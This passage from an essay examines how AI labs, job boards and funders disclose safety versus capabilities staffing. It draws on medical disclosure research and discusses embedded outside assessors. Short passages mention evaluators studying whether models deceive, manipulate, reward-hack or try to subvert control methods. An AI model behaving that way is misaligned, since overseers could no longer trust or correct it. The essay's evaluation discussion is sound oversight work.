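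In a large lab, hiring probably matters much more than resignations. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, but the company now has more than 5,000 staff. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. In a hypothetical 500-person company where 60% of staff are worried about safety, hiring 4,500 more people, 20% of whom are worried, would lower the worried share to 24%. If 50 of the worried staff then resigned and nobody replaced them, it would fall only to about 23%.

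The fear of leaving the least worried in charge is therefore a weak reason for any one pretraining engineer to stay, unless they have unusual authority. It is a better reason for worried staff to care about whom the lab hires. Worried people who stay also may not use their influence. Coxon describes Anthropic as a place where many share the fear and carry on. If so, the company's course would be much the same without them.

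People who leave can keep some influence if they find a useful role outside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, cofounded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the lab most likely to "get everyone killed". Gould and Bostock tested Amodei's waiting period on a model built by the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI.

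## How openly are these roles reported, and what should be disclosed?

To judge whether worried employees change a lab, outsiders need to know roughly how many people there work on safety, how many work on capabilities and how often people move between the two. Labs could look up most of this, since they have to know which team each employee is on, but so far they have published only fragments.

### What the labs publish

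The most direct attempt to collect staff numbers is a company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers. The institute asked each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work and estimate how many full-time technical staff each team had. Five companies completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named several teams, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a staff number. It reported "10+" people in a centre that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks.

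Even complete answers wouldn't have shown how many people work on capabilities, or on both capabilities and safety, because the institute asked only about safety teams and told companies to count each person once, under their main team. Staff numbers also aren't among the index's 37 graded indicators, and Anthropic earned a B+ for information sharing, the best grade in that category, without giving any. Axios points out that the institute campaigns for aggressive action on AI risk and that prominent members of its panel share its concerns. That is a reason for caution about the grades, but it has little bearing on whether a company provided staff numbers.

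The missing numbers aren't evidence of concealment, because a company has a reason to leave out its count of safety staff whether the count is low or high. Publishing a low figure would make the company look careless, and publishing a high one would mean having to defend its definition of safety.

Labs disclose even less about how they divide their computing power. The best-known figure is still the one OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, but OpenAI broke that promise, and the figure doesn't show how much the team used. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a wider decline in disclosure. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, rose from 37 to 58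 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Computing resources were among the major gaps. The score may have fallen partly because the index's compilers revised their criteria and added companies that year.

Contributor lists come closest to showing who did what. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) credited staff under headings such as pretraining, vision and deployment, with subheadings as specific as "training run babysitting". But it combined reinforcement learning and alignment under one heading, which covered work on both the model's refusals and its coding ability. Google's first Gemini report (2023) listed most people only as core contributors or contributors. Anthropic published its 2024 report on Claude 3 under the company's name alone.

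### The 80,000 Hours job board

Many people who want to work on AI safety find openings through the job board run by 80,000 Hours, so its labels matter. In May 2023 a critic complained to the staff that the board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety without warning applicants about the companies' records. The critic recalled in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that some of the jobs looked more like policy lobbying or engineering support. 80,000 Hours was open about its reasoning when people asked. A staff member wrote in February 2024 that the main reason for listing non-safety roles at labs was that they could be the best step for some readers. But someone who saw only the heading could easily have assumed that every job under it was safety work.

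The argument became much sharper after OpenAI's exit contracts became public. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) called for 80,000 Hours to stop listing any of the company's jobs, citing the contracts, the compute pledge and the departures of safety staff who had lost confidence in OpenAI. Raemon thought some people might still do good there, but only with unusual skill and a clear plan, and that a public job board was the wrong way to find them.

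Conor Barnes, who manages the board, agreed that OpenAI had behaved badly but replied that listing a role doesn't endorse the employer. Barnes said that since the news broke, 80,000 Hours had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. It also left out some safety-related roles because it wasn't confident they were focused on safety. Each listing for OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind linked to the 80,000 Hours article on whether to work at such a company.

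Raemon then asked how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI labelled unhelpful jobs "alignment", and estimated a 60% chance that one listed alignment job was really capabilities work. Barnes mostly relied on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams and didn't expect them to be straightforward lies, but would reconsider if a team's published research stopped matching its description. This check is sensible but slow, and it doesn't work for a team that publishes little. Barnes also saw a particular risk of safety work blending into product work on OpenAI's Safety Systems team. An adviser could judge that risk much better with a breakdown of how the team spends its time.

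Other commenters doubted that any disclaimer could stop people from reading a listing as a recommendation. The board described its jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, and one reader couldn't find the disclaimer at all. 80,000 Hours changed the wording. A commenter had the better idea of splitting the board into jobs at organisations 80,000 Hours supports and jobs that might be useful at organisations it doesn't, so that people would see the difference without opening a listing. The same commenter said a survey could settle whether users took listings as endorsements, but nobody in the discussion had run one.

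### What funders know and declare

Funders in this network have sometimes disclosed their ties to labs in detail. When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

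Disclosures also go out of date. In an endnote to its career review, 80,000 Hours declares Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei and her equity in Anthropic and OpenAI. It doesn't mention that Karnofsky himself joined Anthropic in 2025. The note uses the name Coefficient Giving, which the funder adopted late that year, so someone edited it after he took the job. The edit was most likely a careless find-and-replace, because the same page also has "Coefficient Giving" in place of "Open Philanthropy" in the title of Carlsmith's essay. A date beside each declaration would have shown readers how old it was.

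Readers have also asked where grantees end up. Under the post about nine fellowships, one reader said the "biggest unanswered" question was what share of fellows work at frontier labs, and in which roles. A grantmaker who had found fellowships puzzling to evaluate thanked the author. Commenters raised the same question under an essay by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, using figures from MATS. Funders may never have asked programmes to report how many alumni went into capabilities work, and none of this suggests that they are hiding bad results.

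MATS has been more open than most. Critics have been able to argue about its figures, including the corrected ones, because it published them.

### What individuals say about their jobs

OpenAI and Anthropic give much of their technical staff the title "member of technical staff", which can cover both pretraining engineers and interpretability researchers. A reader who finds it on a professional profile therefore learns almost nothing about the person's work. Using the title isn't a sign of evasion, since it has a long history in American industrial research and helps keep ranks flat.

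At the other extreme, Carlsmith's essay covers everything from his equity to the limits on his writing, but few engineers have the time or freedom to write one like it. Interviews are easier to do. Nick Joseph, for example, gave his account of capabilities work on the 80,000 Hours podcast. One critic complained that the show sends guests their questions in advance and lets them withdraw answers. If so, a lab's communications staff could influence what listeners hear, although time to prepare may also help guests answer more accurately.

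When employees say little, outsiders reconstruct careers from professional profiles and author lists. This can go badly wrong, as it did in arguments about the split that produced Anthropic. According to one account, of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team at the time, four were still there later and none had gone to Anthropic. Readers objected that this was literally true but misleading, because many safety-motivated people had worked elsewhere in the company, including the head of interpretability and Dario Amodei, who had led much of its capabilities research. One reader used public information to list who had left, but warned that professional profiles often give a poor picture of what someone did and that labs often can't discuss personnel in public.

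### Does disclosure work? The evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have far more experience with disclosure. Authors who submit papers to leading journals fill in a standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. They list all support for the work since they began planning it, as well as grants, consulting fees, patents, shares and similar interests from the past 36 months. They don't have to say whether any of these is a conflict, so listing an interest doesn't imply that they have one.

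Disclosure forms can fail badly when nobody checks them. In 2018 *The New York Times* and ProPublica reported that the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital, had failed to disclose millions of dollars in industry payments in dozens of papers. Reporters could check the disclosures because US law makes drug and device companies report what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the results. Nobody could check an AI researcher's declaration of equity this way.

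Even honest disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Each received advice from another student who had examined the jar closely. The estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was high.

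Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who gained when the estimator guessed high suggested about $20 if the estimator didn't know about the incentive and about $24 if the estimator did, so disclosure made the advice more biased. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the estimator had been warned, or may have been making up for the scepticism they expected. Estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know.

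Readers can also overreact to disclosures. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and source of funding. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when the summary listed industry funding rather than government funding, and they marked down even rigorous industry-funded trials. In AI, people might dismiss good safety research because its author owns shares in a lab.

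A 2014 study by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found a benefit to disclosure. When advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, requiring them to disclose it led more of them to decline it. So disclosure works best for people who can still avoid the conflict, such as grantmakers and evaluators. Lab engineers rarely can, because shares make up so much of their pay.

People who comment publicly on labs should still state their role and any equity. Unlike the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, a researcher who posts for years has a reputation to protect, and critics can use the declaration to challenge what the researcher says. But readers shouldn't assume that declaring equity removes the bias. People whose judgement decides whether a model is safe to release need a stricter rule. Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to hold no equity in the company, which is better than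 asking them to declare it.

### Yearly counts with fixed categories

Training programmes could end much of the dispute about their alumni by classifying jobs the same way every year. Since safety work is defined by aim and capabilities work by effect, two yes-or-no questions would be enough:

| | Main effect is more capable AI | Main effect is something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Main aim is to prevent serious harm** | Both: building reward models, in some cases | Safety only: model organisms of misalignment |
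| **Main aim is something else** | Capabilities only: making pretraining more efficient | Neither: an unrelated postdoc |

A programme should also say how many people it couldn't trace. Suppose out of 100 alumni, 68 do only safety work, 8 do only capabilities work, 6 do both, 12 do neither, and 6 can't be traced. The share in capabilities work is 8% if the programme counts only the clear cases and 14% if it includes the mixed jobs. It could be as high as 20% if all the untraced alumni do capabilities work too. Publishing all five numbers lets readers calculate the share they think is right.

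Deciding a job's main effect takes judgment, so two people could classify each job separately and report how often they disagreed. Alumni should be able to correct the classifications, because public profiles can be wrong. They should also be asked about their motives in a separate, anonymous question, since nobody can infer motive from a team name.

Labs could report once a year how many of their technical staff fall into each of the same categories, and how many moved between safety and capabilities for more than, say, three months. These figures would show whether a transfer like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026 had lasted.

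### Opening staffing records to outside assessors

Outsiders would have little reason to trust a figure that a lab calculated about itself. But in autumn 2026, two labs began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

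The OpenAI assessors are there to study models rather than staffing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team with four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them.

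Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. The same approach would suit staffing figures. A lab could claim that 20% of its technical staff spent most of the last quarter on safety work, using a published definition. Evaluators could pick 50 technical staff at random and compare the lab's label for each with the work that person had done. A sample that small could be off by about 11 percentage points either way, so the check would catch only large exaggerations.

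The current terms would make such a check harder. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a member of an alignment team told Apollo that they had spent the whole quarter getting a product ready for launch, Apollo would need supporting records or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could at least say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

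Transluce has similar protection. OpenAI can refuse its requests for more access and can ask for redactions, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

METR's review of Anthropic's research pace shows that an assessor can add useful information even when the company redacts most of the evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A lab could slant a staffing figure in the same way, for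 example by counting everyone who had done any safety work, and only someone who had seen the records would notice.

These assessors may not be fully independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Financial auditors with such close ties might have to step aside. Labs also give METR model access and tokens, the units in which they usually charge for using a model.

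The other arrangements also have weaknesses. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, though he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth over $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence. He welcomes OpenAI's programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

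These are good reasons to want several assessors, and eventually a public body. But the figures should still be checked, since checking a staff count takes far less judgement than deciding whether a model is safe.

### Privacy, stigma, harassment and trade secrets

Small numbers can identify people. If a programme reports that one alumnus from a group of 20 joined a pretraining team, the other 19 probably know who it was. Programmes could combine several years' results or round to the nearest five, as Britain's higher education statistics agency does with student numbers. The researcher who compiled the database of nine fellowships shares it only on request, because it contains personal information. This protects the fellows while letting other researchers check the work.

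Stigma could make the data less accurate as well as hurt people. Some people in the community want colleagues to lose status for doing capabilities work. If they succeed, more people with mixed jobs will describe themselves as alignment researchers, and the published share of people working on capabilities will fall even if nobody changes jobs. Neutral questions about the work's aim and effect should reduce this problem. People filling in the medical form similarly list their interests without having to call them conflicts.

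The risk of harassment is a strong argument against publishing names. In November 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone formerly linked to an activist group. A public list of pretraining engineers would give a violent person a set of targets, and everyone else would learn little more from it than from a headcount. Executives and people who comment publicly on their employer are different, because they have already chosen a public role.

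Labs have fair reasons to keep some information secret. If a lab suddenly moved 200 people into one area, rivals could work out what it had discovered. But a rounded yearly percentage, published six months late, would reveal very little. Labs already describe their teams in job adverts, and Anthropic announced how many engineers it had moved to security when the number reflected well on it. US rules also require listed companies, which now include Anthropic, to describe their workforce where it matters to investors. Splitting the technical staff into four categories would be a modest addition. Detailed breakdowns of computing power are more sensitive, so assessors could check those privately and publish only whether the lab had kept its promises.

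### A sample disclosure

An individual disclosure can be much shorter than Carlsmith's essay. It should say what work the person does, how they would classify it, what shares they own in the lab and who checked the text. Giving the shares' value as a multiple or fraction of salary shows readers roughly how large the holding is without revealing the person's exact wealth. On social media, "I do capabilities work at this lab and own shares in it" would be enough, with a link to the full disclosure.

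The engineer here is invented, and has a mixed job of the kind that a title conceals:

> I work on a reinforcement learning team at Example Lab. Over the past six months I spent about 70% of my time building coding tasks that make our models more capable, and the rest finding and fixing tasks that reward cheating. I call this capabilities work with some safety work, because the main effect is a stronger model. I took the job because I think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and I wanted training to be more careful. My checks found a problem that delayed one training run by four days, though someone else might have caught it. My shares in the company are worth more than three years of my salary, and about half haven't vested. I have promised to give away a quarter of them, but the promise isn't legally binding. I have no shares in other AI companies. My employer checked this statement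 for confidential information and removed the name of one project. It didn't ask me to change any opinions. I last updated this statement on 1 December 2026 and will update it again if my team, duties or shares change substantially.
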